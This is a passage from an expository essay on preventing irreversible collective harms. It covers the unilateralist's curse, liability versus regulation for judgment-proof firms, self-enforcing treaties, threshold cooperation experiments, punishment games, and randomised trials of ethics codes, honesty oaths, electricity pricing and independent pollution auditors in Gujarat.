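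If the harm is as large as a typical error in the agents' estimates (one standard deviation), each agent has about a 16% chance of mistaking the initiative for a good one. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 97% with twenty, even though nobody is selfish or biased and most judge correctly. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

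One of their historical examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people there could have introduced wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, but it took only one. Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Persuading people to care more about the common good would not remove the curse, since the agents in the model already care about nothing else. Bostrom and colleagues propose a norm of restraint, the principle of conformity, which asks agents to become less willing to act alone until the group's bias towards action disappears. Agents can start by pooling their evidence, though this fails if they cannot identify one another or if the evidence is dangerous to share. They can also require a larger expected benefit before acting, because an agent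 who alone favours acting has probably made a mistake. In one version of the model, four agents do best if each acts only on an estimate above one standard deviation. For the harmful initiative described above, this cuts the chance that someone acts from 50% to about 9%. For an equally beneficial initiative, the chance falls only from nearly 100% to 94%, so caution rarely prevents a good initiative when several agents could carry it out.

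An agent who remains convinced can still leave the decision to others by obeying existing law, holding a vote, or asking how a vote would probably go. The paper's slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought". This is a kind of value change, but it requires scientists to value deference, whereas most appeals to conscience encourage people to act on their own convictions. A binding rule can impose the same restraint on those who would not defer. With national rules, however, the same problem arises among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of the initiative will permit it.

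The curse also works in reverse when any member of a group can block a proposal. The most pessimistic member then decides, and the group does too little. If each of the same four agents had a veto, they would block a treaty of equal benefit about half the time. Requiring unanimous consent therefore works well for preventing reckless acts but poorly for adopting safeguards against them.

The main objection is that acting alone has often turned out well, as when reformers and scientists did what most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved the past, a concession that an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse"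 Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes. But they suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that the curse may have usefully offset another bias. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders.

The historical record is good evidence about acts whose worst outcome was limited, but weak evidence about single-actor thresholds. The model also has a weakness, because it assumes that errors are independent. Scientists who read the same journals tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them may amount to far fewer independent judges. That makes the unilateralist's curse milder, but also makes a vote among them less reliable.

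### Penalties and firms that cannot pay

A firm may accept a risk of disaster for profit even if it doesn't want the disaster and judges the risk correctly. If it cares only about money, it obeys a rule when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. Suppose a breach is worth 10 million dollars and the authorities detect one breach in five. The penalty must then exceed 50 million to deter the firm. A firm worth 30 million cannot pay that much, so its expected loss is at most 6 million, and it breaks the rule. Raising the fine to 500 million would make no difference. Raising the chance of detection above one third would deter the firm, and so might the threat of prison for its managers, who cannot escape prison by letting the company go bankrupt.

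Lawyers call such a firm judgment proof. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) uses the term for any person or firm unable to pay in full what a court orders. His earlier paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), used the problem to compare liability with rules that apply before any harm. It found that neither is always better and that using both is generally best.

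An earlier version of the model, in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), shows why. A firm decides how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. To serve society best, the firm would weigh that spending against the full expected harm. Under liability alone, it considers only what it would expect to pay after an accident, which is the smaller of the harm and its total assets, multiplied by the chance that anyone sues. If an accident would do $1 billion of damage, the firm has $30 million, and a lawsuit follows half the time, the firm behaves as if the damage were $15 million. A precaution that costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point would save society $10 million on average, but it would save the firm only $150,000, so the firm doesn't take it.

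A rule that applies before harm occurs avoids this problem, but the regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average. Safer firms then spend too much on safety and riskier ones too little. Combining regulation with liability helps, because the standard sets a minimum and the fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms above it. But if firms have too little to lose, or lawsuits are too unlikely, liability adds nothing to regulation.

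Irreversible harm is the extreme case because the damage may exceed the assets of any company. Shavell (2005) examined a requirement that people hold minimum assets before they engage in a risky activity. Such a requirement could work for a chemical store that might do 50 million dollars of damage, but it could not cover the harm from a mirror bacterium.

Another advantage of rules that apply beforehand is that the penalty need only outweigh the gain from a breach, however large the possible harm. Suppose a firm worth 30 million dollars gains 10 million from a breach that raises the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. Under liability alone, its expected loss is at most 300,000 dollars. If an inspector catches one breach in five, the expected loss can reach 6 million. That is still less than the gain, but the authorities can inspect more often, or refuse a licence until the firm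 has installed the safeguard.

Shavell also gives reasons for caution about regulation. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. Besides the chances that a firm will go bankrupt or escape a lawsuit, they include administrative costs and whether the authorities or the firms know more about the danger. With a new technology the firms often know more, so a regulator may set the wrong standard. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) points out that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not any harm occurs. Courts applying a negligence rule save money by examining conduct only after an accident, but that is too late if the first accident must be prevented.

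Conscience can make up for a weak penalty. In the first example, the expected penalty is 4 million dollars less than the gain, so an owner who would give up that much to stay within the law complies. Even an owner indifferent to the law can be deterred if one conscientious employee is willing to report a breach. If this raises the chance of detection from 20% to 40%, the expected penalty becomes 12 million dollars, which is more than the gain. Penalties and informants do not deter someone who wants the catastrophe and does not mind being caught, so only prevention works against such people.

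### Treaties without a world government

No court can fine a state for refusing to join a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett asks which treaties could survive if every state followed its own interests. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), he calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join, given what the others have chosen. The members must also not want to rewrite their obligations, and the outsiders must not want to change what they do.

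Free riding keeps such treaties small. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 3.5 units, and each cut is worth 1 unit to every country. If all ten cut, each gains 6.5. But a country acting alone would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 1, so without a treaty nobody cuts. Three countries cutting together would each lose 0.5, while four would each gain 0.5. A treaty of four is stable because if one country left, the other three would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its 0.5 gain. A treaty of five is unstable because each member gains 1.5, but a country that left would gain 4, since the other four would keep cutting. The treaty therefore stops at four members and produces a net benefit of 26 units across all ten countries, out of a possible 65.

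Value change could solve this problem without anyone becoming completely selfless. A government would make the cut without a treaty if it valued a benefit to each of the other nine countries at 28% of the same benefit to its own country. The difficulty is getting such governments into power in all ten countries and keeping them there.

Barrett discussed another remedy, trade restrictions, in an earlier book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). Suppose each member keeps making its cut and refuses to buy certain goods from non-members, which costs a non-member half a unit for every country in the treaty. If four others have joined, a country gets 2 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining. If six others have joined, it gets 3 outside and 3.5 inside, and if all nine others have joined, 4.5 outside and 6.5 inside. Joining is now better once enough others have joined, so the prisoner's dilemma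 has become a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where nobody joins and one where everybody does. Governments can reach the better one by agreeing that the treaty takes effect only when, say, seven have ratified it, so that nobody risks joining alone. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals combined trade restrictions with a minimum number of ratifications.

The example makes trade restrictions look better than they are because it assumes they cost the members nothing. In practice, countries that refuse to trade also lose business, and outsiders may doubt that they will carry out the restrictions. The restrictions must also do enough economic damage to change an outsider's decision. A government that thinks a weapon is essential to its survival may accept the loss of trade, and at a single-actor threshold, one such government is enough to cause the harm.

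The threat of catastrophe can sometimes serve as the penalty instead. In Barrett's 2013 model, countries face gradual damage from climate change and also a catastrophe if their combined cuts fall short of some threshold. Suppose ten countries each gain 1 from every unit that any of them cuts, and that cutting *x* units costs a country *x*²/2. Without the threat of catastrophe, each would cut 1 unit if acting alone. Suppose also that avoiding the catastrophe takes exactly 150 units, or 15 each. A country that cuts only 1 unit while the others cut 15 gains 98 on balance, before counting its loss from the catastrophe it triggers. If that loss would exceed 98, the country does its share, provided it expects the others to, and a treaty only has to coordinate them. If the loss to each country would be between 12.5 and 98, the group is still better off avoiding the catastrophe, but each country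 does better by holding back, so they are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

All this depends on countries knowing where the threshold lies. If they are unsure, a country that holds back makes catastrophe only somewhat more likely, not certain. Suppose each of ten countries would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, and one more cut, costing 5, would lower its probability by 2 percentage points. The cut is worth 20 to the ten together but only 2 to the country that pays for it, so that country does not make it. Barrett finds that uncertainty about the threshold normally causes coordination to collapse, while uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be matters little. He suggests that the model could also apply to orbital debris. If so, operators might gain more from research into the level of debris at which collisions become self-sustaining than from further warnings about their potential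 losses.

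## Laboratory games in which groups face a disaster threshold

Barrett's treaty models assume that governments pursue their own interests and calculate correctly. Experimenters can test how real people behave by giving a group money that its members risk losing unless they pay enough of it into a common fund. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced such a game. Six players each received €40, and in each of ten rounds they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had not paid in, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

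A player who pays a fair share gives €20 and keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. Only the 90% risk therefore gives players a clear financial reason to reach the target, and *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* reports that only about half of the groups reached it at that risk. Players paid more when the risk was high, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they paid most of the money needed for safety and still faced the risk.

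These players could see what others had paid in earlier rounds but could not exchange promises. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes two later games that gave groups more help. One began with three rounds in which the software made three poor players pay the maximum and three rich players pay nothing. When players then chose their own payments without making pledges, the rich still paid much less. When players could make nonbinding pledges, however, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor believed them, and far more groups escaped the loss. The other game, by Milinski and two colleagues, added an interim target halfway through, which modestly improved the success rate.

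*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after their group had fallen behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders.

### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the prediction that cooperation collapses when nobody knows where the threshold lies. They recruited 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, and put them in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1.00 each. Every contributed chip paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group's contributions fell short of the threshold, each player lost €15. Players also had €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall.

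Before contributing, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw the proposals and pledges, which were not binding. The players then chose their contributions simultaneously, and played for money only once. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15. Others knew the threshold, but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set knew the loss, but knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips. The rest knew neither exactly. A computerised spinning wheel determined the unknown values at the end.

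Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips, and nine of the ten players give 15 each, for a total of 135. The tenth player can reach the threshold by giving ten cheap chips and five costly ones. These 15 chips cost the player €6, return €0.75 and avert a loss of €15, so the player ends up €9.75 better off than by giving nothing.

If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to its giver and €2.00 to the whole group. Giving a costly chip therefore benefits the group but loses money for the player, who pays €1.00 for it. Giving a cheap chip would earn a player more than its €0.10 cost, but only if the group had already reached 100. If all ten players give only their cheap chips, they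 just reach 100, where disaster is still certain. A player who then takes one back saves €0.10 and loses only €0.05, so players who cared only about money would end up giving nothing.

The table shows what a player would expect to earn in euros, leaving out the €20.

| | Threshold known to be 150 | Threshold between 100 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone gives an equal share of the safe total** | 12.50 | 10.00 |
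| **The player gives nothing, the others give their share** | 2.75 | 17.00 |
| **Everyone gives nothing** | −4.00 | −4.00 |

The game is therefore a coordination game when players know the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma when they don't.

The groups behaved much as expected from these payoffs. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster, including all ten that were unsure how large the loss would be. None of the 20 groups with an unknown threshold avoided it. Sixteen gave too little to be safe at any possible threshold, and the other four had at most a 20% chance before the wheel was spun. Groups contributed an average of 151 and 156 chips in the two treatments with a known threshold, and 77 and 80 in the two without.

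Among players who knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. Among players who did not know the threshold, 82% of those who knew the size of the loss gave less than they had pledged, as did 75% of those who did not know it. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked players why they had chosen their pledges, most of those who did not know the threshold said they had wanted to encourage others to contribute.

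The experimenters had assigned students to the treatments at random, and general trust was similar across them, with 21% to 27% in each saying they trusted other people "very much". But about half of the players who knew the threshold said they had very much trusted their partners to keep their pledges, compared with about a tenth of those who didn't know it. Changing the payoffs changed whether people kept their word, without any attempt to change their values. The 98% is weak evidence of conscience, though, because keeping a pledge also paid.

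Some players were more generous than pure self-interest would predict. With an unknown threshold, about three in ten gave nothing, but slightly more than that gave exactly ten chips. Ten cheap chips cost their giver €0.50 after the return and earned the other nine players €4.50 in total. Many players were therefore willing to make a small sacrifice, but not to give the costly chips that the group needed for safety.

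Both failures with a known threshold occurred because one person gave far less than they had pledged. There were two such people among 200, or 1%. At that rate, a group of 100 would have only a 37% chance of containing none. A group could protect itself by giving extra. If all ten players gave 17 chips, any nine of them would supply 153, so one defector could do no harm. But a margin that wide would bring back free riding, because each player would be better off giving nothing if the others had already made the group safe.

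### How precisely a group must know the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked how much uncertainty a group can tolerate in their follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. If the possible thresholds span *R* chips, contributing one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*R*. This is worth €15/*R* to the contributor, who also gets the €0.05 return. Contributing a €1.00 chip therefore pays off only if *R* is no more than about 15.8, so groups should cooperate when the range is ten chips but not when it is twenty.

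They ran three new treatments with 100 students each and compared them with two from the first experiment.

| Possible thresholds | Value of a costly chip to its giver | Average group contribution | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150 exactly** | depends on the others | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
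| **140 to 160** | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| **100 to 200** | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Groups' chances of avoiding disaster dropped sharply where the calculation had predicted. With a threshold range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that did not reach certain safety still had between a 30% and an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, the group that contributed the most gave 139 chips, one short of having any chance.

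The tolerable range also depends on the size of the loss. If disaster cost each player €95 instead of €15, a costly chip would be worth €1.00 to its giver even if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. An irreversible harm may be very large compared with the cost of preventing it, so uncertainty could reduce cooperation less than it did in Magdeburg. But this holds only if decision-makers expect to bear the loss themselves. A minister who will have left office by then does not, and neither does a firm that can lose no more than its assets.

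### Warnings that arrive partway through

Scientists may learn more about a threshold as it comes closer, for instance by noticing that an ecosystem recovers more slowly from disturbances. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a warning would help a group avoid disaster if it had started without knowing where the threshold was. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia for a version of Milinski's game in which six players started with $40 each and played ten rounds. Players made proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds, and lost 90% of their remaining money if the group fell short of the threshold.

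Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. The average probability of avoiding disaster was 90% with a known threshold, 42% with an uncertain threshold and no warning, 38% after the vague warning, and 61% after the precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but with only ten groups in each treatment, the rise from 42% to 61% could easily be due to chance.

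Uncertainty looks less destructive here than in Magdeburg, where almost no group with a wide range had any chance of avoiding disaster. This is partly because the range here started at zero, so a group that contributed the average of about $101 had a 42% chance of being safe. In Magdeburg the range started at 100 chips, and most groups contributed less than that.

The groups with the precise warning could easily have afforded to remove all risk by paying in $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did. Most aimed for about $120, which saved about $2 per player and left the group with a 50% chance of disaster.

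A group may also learn from a warning that the threshold is closer than anyone thought. Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, tested this in 2026 with 750 people recruited online, who played in groups of five with 40 tokens each. The warned groups at first believed that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that it was really between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155. They raised their contributions sharply, but only 28% of the groups given the wider range and 36% of those given the narrower range reached a total of 150 tokens. Among groups that knew from the start only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, 28% reached that total. Neither warning made a statistically significant difference.

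The lost time may explain much of this. Five players giving the maximum of four tokens per round could add only 100 tokens in the last five rounds. A group that had contributed 50 by halfway, on pace for the original goal of 100, could therefore reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round. The warning helped more with the original goal. All the groups that received the precise warning reached 100 tokens, compared with 80% of those that faced the lower range throughout and received no warning, though the difference was only marginally significant.

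Even groups that knew the threshold did not always reach it. Every group reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached one of 150. When the threshold is 100, a player who pays a fair share keeps 20, compared with 4 if nobody pays and disaster follows. When it is 150, the player keeps only 10, so players gain less by cooperating and lose more if they wrongly trust others to pay.

### Penalties imposed by other players

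None of these threshold games let players penalise one another. Players who resented a free rider could only withhold their own contributions, which made disaster more likely for everyone. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a background paper for the World Bank, Irwin recommends letting cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. In the Magdeburg game with a threshold from 100 to 200, a fine of just over €0.80 for each costly chip withheld would have been enough to make full contributions a stable outcome, though deciding who would impose the fine is harder than setting its size.

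Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter's *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) studied punishment in a game with no disaster threshold. Players in groups of four received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player who kept all 20 therefore ended up with 12 more than if they had contributed them, at the others' expense. In some rounds, players could then spend a token to take three from someone else. The groups changed every round so that no two players met twice, which meant a punisher could never benefit if the target behaved better later.

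More than four in five players punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average, although a player who cared only about money would never have done so. About three-quarters of the players gave at least 15 tokens in the last round with punishment, while about three-quarters gave five or fewer in the last round without it. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment largely to anger at free riders. The penalties led people who would have preferred to keep their tokens to contribute, but other players imposed them only because they felt strongly enough about fairness to pay for them.

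In that experiment, the experimenters decided when players could punish. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let players decide. They divided 84 participants into populations of twelve. Before each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could do neither. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. Contributions in the other group then fell almost to zero, while players in the group with sanctions contributed more and eventually earned more. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined the group with sanctions, where nearly everyone contributed almost everything they could. Many players raised their contributions as soon as they switched to that group.

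This result is encouraging for binding safeguards, since people who had avoided a rule came to choose it without anyone converting them first. But they learned by watching the alternative fail over many rounds, which is impossible when crossing the threshold is irreversible. The two groups were also separate, so free riders who stayed where nobody could punish them reduced only their own group's earnings, and the others could leave. People cannot escape the effects of a state's refusal to join a treaty on ozone or mirror bacteria by moving elsewhere.

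Players can also punish people who cooperate. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter compared students in 16 cities using a similar four-player, ten-round game. In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players aimed nearly all their punishment at people who had contributed less than they had. In others, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, they also often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, perhaps in revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston, and in several cities punishment did not raise cooperation.

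Antisocial punishment was more common where people found tax evasion and fare dodging easier to excuse, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot show whether these conditions cause antisocial punishment or result from it. Still, the ability to punish supported cooperation in one city but not in another, apparently because the players disagreed about who deserved punishment. Nikos Nikiforakis also found in 2008 that players punished and cooperated less when those they punished could retaliate.

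These results are evidence against leaving enforcement to whoever feels aggrieved. They apply less to a regulator that can fine only those who break a published rule, or to treaty members that agree on trade restrictions in advance. Both arrangements establish beforehand who deserves a penalty, though they still need officials or governments willing to impose it.

### What student games can show about states and firms

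Experiments like these are good at isolating causes. The Magdeburg students differed only by chance, so the uncertainty itself must explain why some groups cooperated and others did not. The results also suggest that grave danger is not always enough to make people cooperate, and that people will sometimes give something up for strangers. However, the experiments cannot provide realistic success rates. Hurlstone and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to choose thresholds and endowments that match the real climate problem, and they urge caution in applying their results to the Paris Agreement's temperature targets.

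Milinski thought his result was a bad sign for the real world. He told Inter Press Service that cooperation declines as groups get larger, and that climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game. His players understood the problem and had a clear goal and simple rules, yet half the groups failed. The Magdeburg groups had ten members instead of six and did much better when they knew the threshold, so size is clearly not decisive between six and ten members. Unlike the students, governments can negotiate for years, inspect one another and attach penalties to a treaty, and they may stand to lose far more than €15.

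Other features of the games probably make cooperation look easier than it is. The software reported every contribution accurately, whereas a state or firm can hide what it is doing. All the players accepted that the threshold existed. In Magdeburg they had equal resources and faced the same loss. They also played five practice rounds with changing partners before the one that counted, so they could adjust after seeing a group fail.

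A student also decides alone, while a government answers to voters and a manager to owners. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) made the game a little more like politics by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. Milinski and his co-authors reported in a fuller account that when countries elected representatives to play for them, voters tended to choose selfish players. The fairer representatives then paid more and made up almost all of the shortfall, so the groups could still reach safety.

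That kind of compensation is possible only when the threshold is cumulative. If one laboratory releases a dangerous organism, the others cannot make up for it by being twice as careful.

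## Trials of oaths, ethics codes and audits

Laboratory games show how people respond to a danger invented by an experimenter. Randomised trials test an actual remedy, such as an oath or an audit, by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Because chance decides who gets it, selection cannot explain a difference between the groups.

### Ethics codes and honesty oaths

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, intends its ethics code to guide the decisions of people who work with computers. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it does. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting a job at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards.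 The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software hid the true emissions of diesel cars from inspectors. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 said they would write software to evade a test, as did 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

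The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Its results are consistent with anything from a 13-percentage-point fall in the share willing to cheat to a 24-point rise. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the trial measured only what a code adds to a general reminder. Participants were describing what they would do, and their answers had no consequences for them. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect.

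Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards had agreed to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But this knowledge was not randomly assigned, and students who followed the news may have been more careful anyway.

An oath is a greater commitment than a code because the person who takes it makes a promise. Research on oaths has had setbacks. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers later failed to reproduce the effect, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 because one of its experiments used fabricated data. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) describes a meta-analysis of 124 results that found a modest benefit from oaths and similar pledges, but also signs that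 journals had favoured successful trials. Field studies of oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud gave mixed or null results.

The same team then compared 21 oaths in a single trial, published as *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025). The 21,506 participants, in Britain and the United States, earned a little money in an online sorting task. They reported their own earnings and paid 35% of the reported sum in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Some took no oath, and each of the others took one of the 21. A panel of researchers had proposed and voted on nearly all of the oaths.

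Without an oath, 31.3% of participants under-reported their earnings, and 9.4% claimed to have earned nothing. Ten of the 21 oaths raised compliance, the share of earnings that people reported, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain across all 21 was 3.9 points. In the most effective oath, people declared that they would be honest when reporting their final income from the sorting task. Among those who took it, 18.5% under-reported and 4.8% claimed to have earned nothing. The best result among 21 is usually partly due to luck, and correcting for this reduced the oath's gain from 8.5 points to 7.4.

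The most successful oaths either named the exact act or stated that misreporting was forbidden. People who declared themselves honest, swore on their honour or promised to earn their fellow citizens' trust did not clearly behave better than people who took no oath. The oaths that worked may therefore have removed an excuse without changing what people cared about, since it is hard to claim to have misunderstood a rule one has just repeated. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to self-image failed because participants were anonymous and had nobody to impress. The result may therefore not apply to professional ceremonies, such as those where doctors take an oath in front of colleagues. Even the best wordings were not clearly better than a plain promise to be honest after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

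The trial also offers some evidence on whether persuasion works on the least willing. Participants who scored low on a personality measure of honesty and humility cheated more, but there was no clear sign that oaths were less effective for them. This is encouraging, although participants had little to gain by cheating, since the average person owed about 24 pence in tax. Together they withheld £738, or 14.2% of the tax due.

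People who draft an oath may not be able to predict whether it will work. The researchers who had helped design the trial ranked the oaths beforehand by how well they expected them to work, and their ranking had almost no relation to the actual one. They could find the best wording only by testing 21 oaths on about a thousand people each. A laboratory that wanted an oath to prevent one irreversible release could not compare wordings this way.

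### A moral appeal and a higher price

Oaths worked slightly better when people took them just before reporting their income than before the sorting task, which raises the question of how long such effects last. *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives* (Ito, Ida and Tanaka, 2018) examined this with 691 households near Kyoto, whose meters recorded electricity use every half hour. On very hot or cold weekdays, when supplies were tight, 154 households received a message asking them to use less during three peak hours. Another 384 learned that the price in those hours would rise from about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour to 65, 85 or 105. The remaining 153 received neither message.

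The appeal at first cut electricity use by 8%, but the effect faded as the researchers repeated the appeal, and the average over the summer was 3%. The higher prices cut use by 14% to 17%, depending on the price, and this reduction faded much less. After a break of about three months, the appeal worked as well as it had at first, but its average effect over the winter was again only about 3%. A government might therefore use an appeal to get through a short emergency, but it would be poor protection against a danger that lasts for decades.

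When the researchers withdrew both measures, the households that had paid higher prices continued to use less electricity, while those that had received only appeals returned to their usual consumption. In a survey, the households that had paid more reported new habits, such as using air conditioners and heaters more carefully. They did not seem to have bought more efficient appliances. One might have expected the effect of persuasion to outlast that of outside pressure.

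The comparison is somewhat unfair to persuasion because a text message is one of its weakest forms. But the participants were volunteers, who should have been receptive. Only 1,659 of the 40,710 customers whom Ito and colleagues invited confirmed that they would take part, and participants received about $240 each. The price was also not a prohibition, since a household that badly wanted to stay cool could pay it.

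*Randomizing Religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2021) reports a trial of something closer to conversion, an evangelical Protestant programme that taught theology and Christian values to thousands of very poor households in the Philippines. Six months after the programme ended, the people it had reached were more religious than a comparison group. After thirty months the difference in the intensity of their religious life had disappeared, although more of them now called themselves Protestant. The trial shows that teaching can change people's commitments, though much of the change may fade within three years. It was mainly about the effect of religion on income and well-being, so it cannot show whether converts become less willing to endanger others.

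### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

In Kyoto a meter recorded what each household did, but regulators of factories often have to rely on measurements from people who may have reasons to lie. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Under the rules, a plant that submits no audit can lose its water and electricity, and an auditor who files false reports can lose its certificate. But plants hired and paid their own auditors, who had more to gain from a reputation for leniency than for accuracy.

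Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped samples. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). All 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions took part, and about half stayed under the old system.

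The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the other half and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' received more money.

Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent engineers to plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false figure would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

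Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new arrangement. The auditors' character can't easily explain this difference, because the same firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. In Gujarat, a change in incentives was enough to make auditors more accurate, though indifferent inspectors may still not look very hard, as defenders of conversion fear.

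The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction was between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters. One explanation is that more honest audits made punishment more likely only for plants that the regulator was already willing to punish. When its inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, the regulator warned the plant of closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for readings under 1.5 times the limit.

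Duflo and colleagues tested their changes only as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They doubt that some would work alone. Without rechecks, for instance, auditors might have kept the extra money from a higher fee as profit. Reported pollution jumped when payment for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other changes at the start of the second year could also have contributed.

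Under the new arrangement, as under the old one, about three in ten plants filed no audit in a typical year, and these may have included some of the dirtiest. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking. The reform also needed supporters. The regulator agreed to the experiment and the researchers raised the money for the auditors' fees, whereas industry had sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement.

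### Government audits and village meetings

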